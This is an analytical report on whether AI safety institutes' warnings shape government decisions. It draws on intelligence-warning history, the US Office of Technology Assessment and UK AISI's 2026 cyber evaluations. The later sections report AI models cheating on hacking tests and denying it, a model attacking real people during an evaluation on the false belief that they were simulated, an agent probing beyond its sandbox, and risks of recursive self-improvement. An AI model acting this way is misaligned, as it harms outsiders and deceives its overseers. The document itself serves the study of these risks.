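An institute can give the right officials a correct warning in time and still not change their decision. Roberta Wohlstetter studied a famous American example in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She found that the United States had plenty of relevant intelligence before Japan attacked in December 1941, but that officials lost it in a mass of irrelevant material. She called the relevant clues signals and the rest noise. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes her observation that signals which now look like plain warnings of an air attack were ambiguous at the time, because there was also good evidence for all the wrong interpretations.

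Anyone who works back from a decision about AI can easily make the same mistake, picking out the one briefing that matches what happened and forgetting twenty that pointed elsewhere. An investigator needs to see what else officials were reading that month, including any advice that contradicted the institute's.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces much of it. Schelling thought few governments had ever been more alert than the American government in 1941, but that it was expecting a different attack. He listed ordinary ways a warning can fail. Some intelligence is too secret to give to the people who need it, "like a string of pearls too precious to wear". An alarm may have gone off so often that somebody has disconnected it. A watchman may know his superior will shout at him for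 waking anyone up. People often cannot act until they are sure the moment has come, and by then it is usually too late.

Wohlstetter returned to the subject after the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". She advised preparing a wider choice of responses, so that a government can respond in proportion to an ambiguous warning. Copple (2024) makes the related argument in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that military plans that count on an unambiguous warning give policymakers a false sense of security.

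In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts missing the data. He doubted that reorganising the agencies would fix this. If Betts is right, a record showing that an institute's warning reached a minister's desk does not prove that it influenced the minister's decision.

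A warning that works can discredit the people who gave it, a problem Betts takes from the historian Avi Shlaim. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction turns out false. Suppose an institute reports that a new model can break into a common hospital system. Hospitals repair the system within a week, no attack comes, and a year later members of parliament call the warning a scare. The lack of attacks doesn't show who is right. It would help to know what happened to hospitals that did not make the repair, or whether the repaired ones recorded failed attempts. But the warning changed what the hospitals did whether or not it was correct, so its influence and its accuracy should be judged separately.

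A warning that looks false also makes the next one less persuasive. In May 1973, Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. No war came in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. According to Betts, he therefore failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right.

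Analysts who know this have a reason to hold back. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models when to warn as a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, in which the analyst also considers what the leader wants and how long a response would take. An institute that weighs its warnings this way will sometimes not report a concern, so the absence of a warning does not show that its staff saw nothing.

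### Five questions for each case

1. What did the institute find? The answer should be the result as it stood when officials decided, with its uncertainty, and not a later and firmer version.
2. Who knew it, and when? A junior official may have a report for weeks before the minister hears of it, and the developer may have told them both already.
3. What did officials decide? A speech that praises the finding is not a decision. A ban, a budget or an order to repair systems is, and so is a deliberate choice to do nothing.
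4. What else could explain the decision? Candidates include press coverage, the developer's own disclosures, pressure from allies, and plans that predate the finding.
5. Which test does the evidence pass? Where it passes none because the papers are not public, the accurate answer is that no record of influence has turned up. To say that there was no influence takes positive evidence, such as proof that officials had already decided before they heard of the finding.

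## An earlier advisory body without power: the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by a 1972 law to advise it on technology, and closed it on 29 September 1995. At the time, even its opponents were praising its staff. OTA could not block a project, regulate a company or oblige anyone to act on a report. Its history is complete, unlike that of the AI institutes, and includes a point when its defenders had to show what its advice had been worth.

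### How it worked

In the 1960s members of Congress voted on missiles, aircraft and energy projects with little technical help except from the executive branch, which was usually requesting the funding. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes several members who made the same complaint. Governments that know a frontier model only through its developer's safety report have a similar problem.

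The chairs of congressional committees requested most of the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) studies, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party. According to *The OTA Legacy*, the agency's archive of its own work, staff then checked that interest in the question was broad and bipartisan, and the director took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the Senate and the House.

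For each major study, OTA assembled a panel of experts and interested parties. The panel met two or three times to criticise the work and did not have to reach a consensus. Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft. The board then certified that OTA had considered the relevant interests and had the work reviewed, and authorised its release. OTA sent the full report to the committee and a summary to every member of Congress, and published the report.

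A full OTA study took one to two years. The office had at most 143 permanent employees for most of its last decade, and about 200 people including temporary specialists. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. The 1995 budget was roughly twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, even before adjusting for inflation. OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings.

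OTA had more power to obtain information than AISI or CAISI has. Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and federal agencies had to supply data on request. But Congress barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it worked from other people's measurements. It also had to set out several policy options and their likely consequences, and could not recommend one over the others.

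### What its supporters said it achieved

The fullest list of OTA's achievements comes from Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who led the board in its last year. Houghton told the House in *In Memoriam* (1995) that one OTA study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. He said OTA's repeated work on farm bills had prompted important changes in the Department of Agriculture, and that a study of computers in schools had eventually led to more support for teachers. He also mentioned OTA's part in the debates over the Clean Air Act and Superfund, the federal toxic waste cleanup programme.

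These claims are plausible, but Houghton did not point to a draft or vote that a report had changed. "Helped Congress evaluate" describes conceptual use, meaning that the reports left legislators better informed. Houghton was also proud that both sides cited OTA's reports, as they had over the North American Free Trade Agreement. This suggests that members trusted the facts in the reports, but it does not show that the reports decided who won.

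In a letter printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), Senator Edward Kennedy wrote that OTA had saved the federal government money "many times over" by steering it away from unwise spending. He gave no sum, named no study and described no method. Kennedy had helped to create OTA and had sat on its board from its first meeting, so he was not a neutral judge. We found no figure for OTA's total savings.

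Vary Coates, a senior associate at OTA, made a more modest claim in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, writing that an OTA report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact in Congress. This is believable partly because a former employee had good reason to claim more.

### The Social Security computers

OTA's work on the Social Security Administration's computers is a good place to look for evidence that OTA saved money, because it concerned a large purchase that Congress had not yet fully funded. The agency pays pensions and disability benefits, and in 1994 it paid more than 47 million people a month. OTA studied its computing in 1986 and again in 1994, according to the Social Security Administration's *Reports by OTA*, so anyone who claims savings has to specify which study they mean. The 1994 study dealt with a five-year, $1.125 billion plan to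 replace old terminals with networked personal computers.

In *The Social Security Administration's Decentralized Computer Strategy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Social Security Administration's plan to decentralize its computing was technically sound and that many agencies and companies had already made the same change. But it also found that the agency had planned the purchase of the computers in far more detail than their use. The agency's estimates of costs and benefits gave little idea of how the computers would improve its service. At the time, more than 725,000 disability claims were awaiting a first decision.

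OTA set out several options for Congress, from no new funding for 1995 to the full amount through 1998. Although it could not recommend a single policy, it made its own view of the money fairly clear:

| Fiscal year | Sum at stake | OTA's view in April 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $300 million, already appropriated | Early progress on planning would raise confidence that the agency could use it well |
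| 1995 | $130 million | The agency might be able to justify it if planning kept improving |
| 1996 | $255 million | Approving it early should depend on progress with the 1994 money |
| 1997 and 1998 | $440 million | Not prudent to approve yet |

The $440 million is the most that OTA advised Congress to withhold outright for the time being. It can't be counted as a saving, because Congress could follow the advice and still spend every dollar two years later. Calculating a saving would require an estimate of how many computers the agency would have bought unnecessarily or used badly without the advice.

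The House Appropriations Committee, which had requested the study, had the published report about six months before fiscal year 1995 began in October 1994. The Social Security Administration knew of OTA's concerns earlier because two of its deputy commissioners took part in OTA's workshop and its staff reviewed the work. The report does not give the date when committee members first heard the findings.

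Congress had already approved the 1994 money, so it had only 1995 and later years left to decide. No record was found of what it decided about the $130 million or of any conditions it attached, so it is impossible to tell whether the decision matched OTA's advice, let alone whether the advice caused it.

Even a perfect match could have had other explanations. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, was evaluating the same programme. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (September 1994) made much the same criticism, that plans for using the computers had not driven the decision to buy them. Before OTA published, Vice President Al Gore's review of the federal government had already given high priority to better service at the agency, and the agency had begun to redesign its handling of disability claims. OTA's report added less because Congress would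 have heard the criticism from GAO anyway. The two findings also weren't fully independent, because GAO staff had reviewed OTA's study.

The report came early enough to influence the 1995 budget, but that is only weak evidence that it did. A committee report that attached OTA's own milestones to the funding would be much stronger evidence, and none was found. The study may still have had an effect, but it is not a documented case of an adviser saving public money.

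### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own budget. The House voted to move OTA's functions into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, about a third less than OTA was getting. On 20 July 1995 the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have saved the office, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from COSSA, an association of social scientists. FYI's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995) reports that negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close OTA a week later.

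Critics had complained for years that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said its reports came out after Congress had written the legislation they could have influenced. Leary reported that a study normally took 18 months to two years (*Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, 1995). Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation, but said researchers gave interim reports and testified about unfinished work when asked. Houghton counted more than one committee appearance a week at the busiest times. If members used that testimony, the final report's publication date is a poor guide to when the findings reached them.

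The main argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, argued that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. In the same debate he conceded that OTA had done "a good job" and employed "good, solid professionals". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO consisted of auditors and accountants, that the research service was busy answering members' requests, and that neither had the people or the time for long technical studies.

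Later events support Inouye, though not conclusively. Congress at first asked more of the National Academies, the national scientific advisory bodies, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. GAO began a trial assessment only after Congress set aside up to $500,000 for one in 2001, and it produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it opened a new office for this work and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, almost as many as OTA's permanent staff. Other bodies could do OTA's work, as Packard had said, but for years they did little of it. That may also mean most members of Congress did not miss OTA much.

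Some Republicans also thought that OTA was biased. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, and the journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that its studies followed Kennedy's interests and opinions. The quarrel grew worse over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, generally praised OTA's independence and quality control but accused one of its divisions of trying to discredit the missile shield. Experts from the programme's office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's study of the shield. OTA's director sent the study to three reviewers, who commended it and told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

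Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House as a Democrat, defended the study in 2016, saying that OTA had concluded the shield would not work as claimed and had reported that. His defence doesn't settle whether the study was fair. But leading Republicans on the board, including Houghton and Senator Orrin Hatch, fought to keep OTA open. They probably wouldn't have done so if they thought it was working for the Democrats.

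OTA's neutrality may have contributed to its closure in another way. John Gibbons, who had directed it for 14 years, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." OTA dealt mainly with committee leaders, so many of the members who gained power in 1995 hardly knew it. Its $22 million budget was easy to cut because so few of the people voting had ever used its work.

### What carries over to the AI institutes

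OTA advised Congress, which debated and voted in public, and anyone could read OTA's reports. AISI and CAISI work inside the executive branch, where a minister can act on a finding the same day without a vote, but can also ignore it without anyone outside knowing. An institute should therefore be able to influence decisions more easily than OTA could, but outsiders should have more difficulty documenting that influence.

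The institutes also have far less time than OTA had. Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in hacking skill within about half a year, so a two-year study of a single model would reach officials long after similar abilities had become free to download. OTA offered interim briefings as a supplement to its reports. For an AI institute, such briefings have to be the main product, with less outside review than OTA's reports received.

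OTA analysed existing evidence, so its critics could argue that other experts could analyse the same material. The institutes can better rebut the charge of duplication, at least for tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

Dependence on a few powerful users is a risk for the institutes too. OTA lost its most important users in a single election, even though it served dozens of committees. An institute whose influence runs through one adviser to a prime minister, or a few officials in the White House, could lose that influence with one resignation. An institute that finds fault with a technology its government is promoting can also expect resentment, whether or not the finding is right. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking OTA over missile defence in 1988, four years after the Heritage Foundation's paper.

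A statute would not guarantee the survival of AISI or CAISI, which both still lack one. Congress never repealed OTA's statute but stopped funding the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget for 2020 included no money for it.

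## British cyber tests and the defensive measures of 2026

Unlike OTA, AISI takes its own measurements, and it has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In 2026 it published several alarming results, and the British government announced a series of measures against AI-assisted attacks. The results mostly came before the measures, but officials seldom cited one as their reason for acting.

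### How AISI tests hacking skill

The simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Each challenge tests a single skill. A real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack.

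AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on it, from exploring the network to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI records how often a model finishes the attack. It also records the average number of steps completed, so it can compare models that never finish.

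The model starts with access to the network. It faces no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test does not penalize it for actions that would set off an alarm. A model that completes the test can therefore attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, once someone has given it access. AISI could not say whether such a model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Low scores are hard to interpret too, because AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and expected scores to keep rising beyond that limit. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats to reach the flag gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on its cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five had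 cheated and that most did not admit it when asked.

### April: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI had tested it before release and published its results within two weeks. Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve a year earlier.

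Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Mythos failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against taking comfort from this, because the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers and the test therefore showed little about its skill with industrial machinery.

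AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. It referred them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

Ministers responded quickly. In mid-April the technology secretary and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published a letter urging businesses to take specific steps to protect themselves. On 22 April, in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including help for small and medium-sized businesses. He asked large organisations to sign a pledge to make security a board responsibility. He also said the government was preparing AI-powered defences on a national scale.

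All of this fits AISI's finding, because basic protection for small firms becomes more valuable if a model can take over weakly defended networks. The dates fit too, since AISI had its results before the speech. But all Jarvis said about AISI's tests of Mythos was that they had taken place, and he gave no scores. As evidence of the model's power, he said it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about. That figure isn't in AISI's report, so it probably came from Anthropic.

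Jarvis also had reasons unconnected with Mythos. The NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before, and he dwelt on the damage an attack had done to the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The speech came 15 days after Anthropic's announcement, and governments rarely find £90 million that quickly, so the money was probably already in preparation. AISI is more likely to have influenced the letter to businesses, because ministers can write a letter in a few days. Jarvis mentioned the letter just after AISI's test, but did not say the test had prompted it.

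### May to September: a faster trend

Around the beginning of May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought hacking skill was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, governments should expect hacking skill in models from every leading developer, including developers that never tried to build it.

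Later in May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anthropic had improved the model without releasing it under a new name, so a government that tests each model only at launch can miss such a change.

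AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported these results together with an estimate of the trend. It measures a hacking task by the time a human expert would need for it, and asks how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

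$$2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether a new trend had begun, partly because it had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

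METR, a research nonprofit, had published data implying a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, so officials could have learned of a similar trend without AISI.

AISI wrote that it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and that it works with the NCSC, which advises businesses. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and cyber defence. It said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." AISI had written in May that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling "on the order of months, not years". The similar wording is at best a slight hint that the alliance drew on AISI's work. The phrase is common, and AISI was describing a doubling time while the alliance was predicting when a transformation would arrive.

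After a warning in May from the head of GCHQ, the NCSC announced a "Cyber Shield" that would use frontier AI to find and respond to threats across the country. Futurescot reported that the NCSC had developed the plan with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which suggests that the plan predates the department's break-up on 22 July. AISI, then part of that department, had written an article with the NCSC before publishing its Mythos results. The article, introduced in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, was about using AI to harden systems, detect threats and automate the response to them. It resembles the Cyber Shield more closely than any test score does, so if AISI influenced the plan, it may have done so through this joint work.

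In July AISI reported that open-weight models were catching up in hacking skill, though a joint test with CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American ones. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a matching rise in attacks. It also reported a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, who expected attacks to grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could.

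### The July incident

Testing dangerous abilities can put people at risk. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI itself disclosed the incident, describing "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

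AISI then reran the evaluation in simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published the findings on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

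Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test when the model appears to believe that nothing is real, because the model in the July incident reasoned the same way when its targets were real. AISI had also reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI had seen an earlier sign that its test environment was not fully sealed. In April it described an experiment in which an AI agent confined to its research platform worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. On 1 October AISI published an account of the security changes it had made since the incident and the work that remained.

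Decisions about whether to run tests like these should account for the chance of harming outsiders, which rises as models improve. AISI is not alone in running this risk. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. But a public body whose purpose is to protect people from AI has more to lose from such an accident. AISI did learn something from the incident that it had not learned from its planned tests, and the incident may have influenced policy more than any score on a cyber range.

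### The package of 12 October

On 12 October the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport jointly announced measures against the growing risks of AI. Most were commitments to study a problem or design a response.

The most concrete measure would extend two pilot projects that used frontier AI to defend government systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits the pilots with helping to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. These results clearly support the decision, since the government tried something, counted the results and chose to do more of it. But the evidence came from using AI on real government systems, and the government did not need AISI's scores on simulated networks to justify the decision.

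The government also said it would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from risks including loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight. It would also look for ways to identify and report near misses. AISI and the NCSC were already working on how the country should respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for. The government also promised to support methods of checking developers' claims about how they build and test their systems, and said details would follow.

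The plans for near misses and AI agents closely match the July incident, which was the kind of event a near-miss scheme would record. Officials knew about the incident because AISI had disclosed it by then. However, the incidents at AI companies that summer would have justified the same measures. A draft of the package from before July would help show whether the July incident influenced the plans, but none has been found.

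AISI co-wrote the package, so its staff could have shaped the measures in meetings without anyone citing a test. The institute therefore probably had some influence, but there is little reason to attribute the measures to any particular finding.

In a speech in London the same day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the public had in recent weeks heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously. By his account, then, the government was responding partly to warnings from inside the industry. Narayan also said that a country cannot isolate itself when anyone can obtain capable models. AISI's July finding on open-weight models supports this, but the models already free to download are also evidence for it.

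Beyond testing, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", to make AI a central concern of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to give AISI a significant part in developing technical standards. In the announcement he also asked companies to hold back voluntarily, telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

The officials who wrote the package were acting on forecasts, and probably not in response to a rise in AI-assisted attacks, because experts had still not seen such a rise as late as 3 November. The forecasts included AISI's trend, the Five Eyes alert, the NCSC's warnings and the developers' own statements, which all pointed in the same direction.

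### The Budget

HM Treasury announced most of the new money on 24 October. On Budget day, 28 October, Chancellor John Healey added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the government also committed £24 million to cyber security in public services such as hospitals, schools and local councils. The safety and security measures come to £479 million. Koopman's total of more than £700 million also includes support for British technology firms.

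The largest item, £165 million, was for protection against biological threats, so AISI's cyber tests are not relevant to it. For each of the other measures, the table lists the AISI work that fits it best and another explanation for the measure.

| Measure | AISI work that fits | Other likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the government's AI defence pilots | Joint article with the NCSC on AI for defence | More than 1,000 vulnerabilities found by the pilots |
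| Near-miss reporting and plans for incidents with AI agents | July incident | Similar incidents at AI companies |
| £120 million for AISI | Its test results as a whole | Public alarm about incidents at AI companies |
| £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure | Mythos Preview's capture-the-flag results | The pilots, and record numbers of software patches |
| £60 million for the Cyber Shield | Joint article with the NCSC on AI for defence | The NCSC's existing plan |
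| £40 million for the agentic security unit | July incident and September simulations | Similar incidents at AI companies |
| £24 million for cyber security in public services | Mythos Preview's success on a weakly defended network | Ordinary cyberattacks |

In the statements found for this report, no official gives a particular AISI result as the reason for any of these measures. AISI's later results are least likely to have influenced the £60 million for the Cyber Shield, because the NCSC had announced the project before the Budget and Jarvis had spoken of national AI defences in April.

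The £120 million is better evidence than praise that ministers value AISI, because they could have spent the money on something else. The Treasury wanted Britain to stay "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks", and said that AISI would test new systems and develop technical standards. But a government under pressure over AI also has a political reason to fund the body that tests it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the funding to alarm over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing.

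The NCSC kept issuing warnings after the Budget. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. He pointed to suppliers fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and to more than a thousand patches in one month for the Linux operating system (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Like Jarvis in April, he based his case on flaws in real software, which a business audience can grasp more easily than a score on a simulated network.

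Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open-weight models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The finding supports AISI's April advice about basic protection. The timing also means that the NCSC may have seen early signs of the rise in October, before it told the public.

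### December: Zero Energy

By the summer, The Last Ones was so easy that it no longer separated the best models. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

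The results came out on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but its successor GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 probably has a true success rate above 74%. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

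AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict the models' use for hacking, so a member of the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the models found routes that the designers did not know existed, which no model had needed to do on The Last Ones.

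Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Ministers had set up AISI so that advances in AI would not take the government by surprise, but the speed of progress surprised AISI itself. The institute now needs a harder range to measure the next advance properly.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two weeks before AISI published, it said the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Officials had little reason to doubt this warning, so AISI's confirmation added less than it would have if OpenAI had reassured them. For GPT-6 Astra, officials could also consult a private evaluator, Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave that model 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the same two models scored 100% and zero. The range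 showed a difference between the models that Irregular's simulated attacks missed because they were too easy, although Irregular found larger gaps on other tasks and also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems.

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, with a post by Peter Haigh titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the post called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security patches within hours.

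This NCSC post has the clearest documented link to an AISI test of any British response in 2026. The NCSC cited the result and must have known about it in advance to publish on the same day. It had already been warning organisations about AI-assisted attacks for months, so the result may have changed the urgency and timing of its advice more than the substance. An earlier draft of the post, or a comparison with the patching deadlines it recommended before December, could show whether the substance changed too.

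## The British institute's warning to the Prime Minister, November 2026

Two days before the NCSC responded to Zero Energy, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister about a broader risk than hacking. Their four-page letter, dated Sunday 29 November 2026, described how companies increasingly use AI to build their next AI models, and why people might lose control of the process. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, cited the letter the next afternoon to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. The letter came out the same day at his request.

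AISI has no stronger tool than a direct warning to the head of government, so the letter is a good test of what such a warning can achieve.

### AI that builds AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) recounts this argument in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and regards the idea as speculative.

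The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, distinguishes AI R&D automation, which companies already practise, from its full form, recursive self-improvement, which might follow. AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. In recursive self-improvement, AI would do all of this work without human intervention, and each generation would build the next.

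As a hypothetical example of how the loop could speed up progress, suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The next two models take six months and three months, so the company builds three generations in 21 months instead of 36. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every generation still takes 12 months. Work that AI cannot do also limits the speedup. If people must still do a tenth of the research at their usual speed, research as a whole can go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes.

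GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges both obstacles but cites preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome them. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, and companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to add the equivalent of millions of researchers. AISI is more cautious and says there are reasons for progress to slow as well as speed up.

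Faster research would bring forward dangerous abilities, such as those needed for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave governments and developers less time to measure new models and test protections against them. AISI adds that as AI does more of the research, each generation of models shapes the next one more, so an unnoticed fault in one model could end up in its successors.

### The evidence behind the warning

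De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), lists many of the letter's figures. It gets the publication date wrong by a day, but its figures for Anthropic's research broadly agree with those in GovAI and Salvaggio. Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) adds that the letter drew on AISI's finding, public since May, that hacking skill was improving ever faster.

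| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work that an OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | Almost six eight-hour days, up from half a day at the start of 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads under human supervision | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Speed at which models improve | About twice the earlier speed | METR, using internal company data |
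| Test runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test | 85% | AISI |

The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development therefore came mainly from the companies that build it. METR's estimate probably comes from a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help other companies, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

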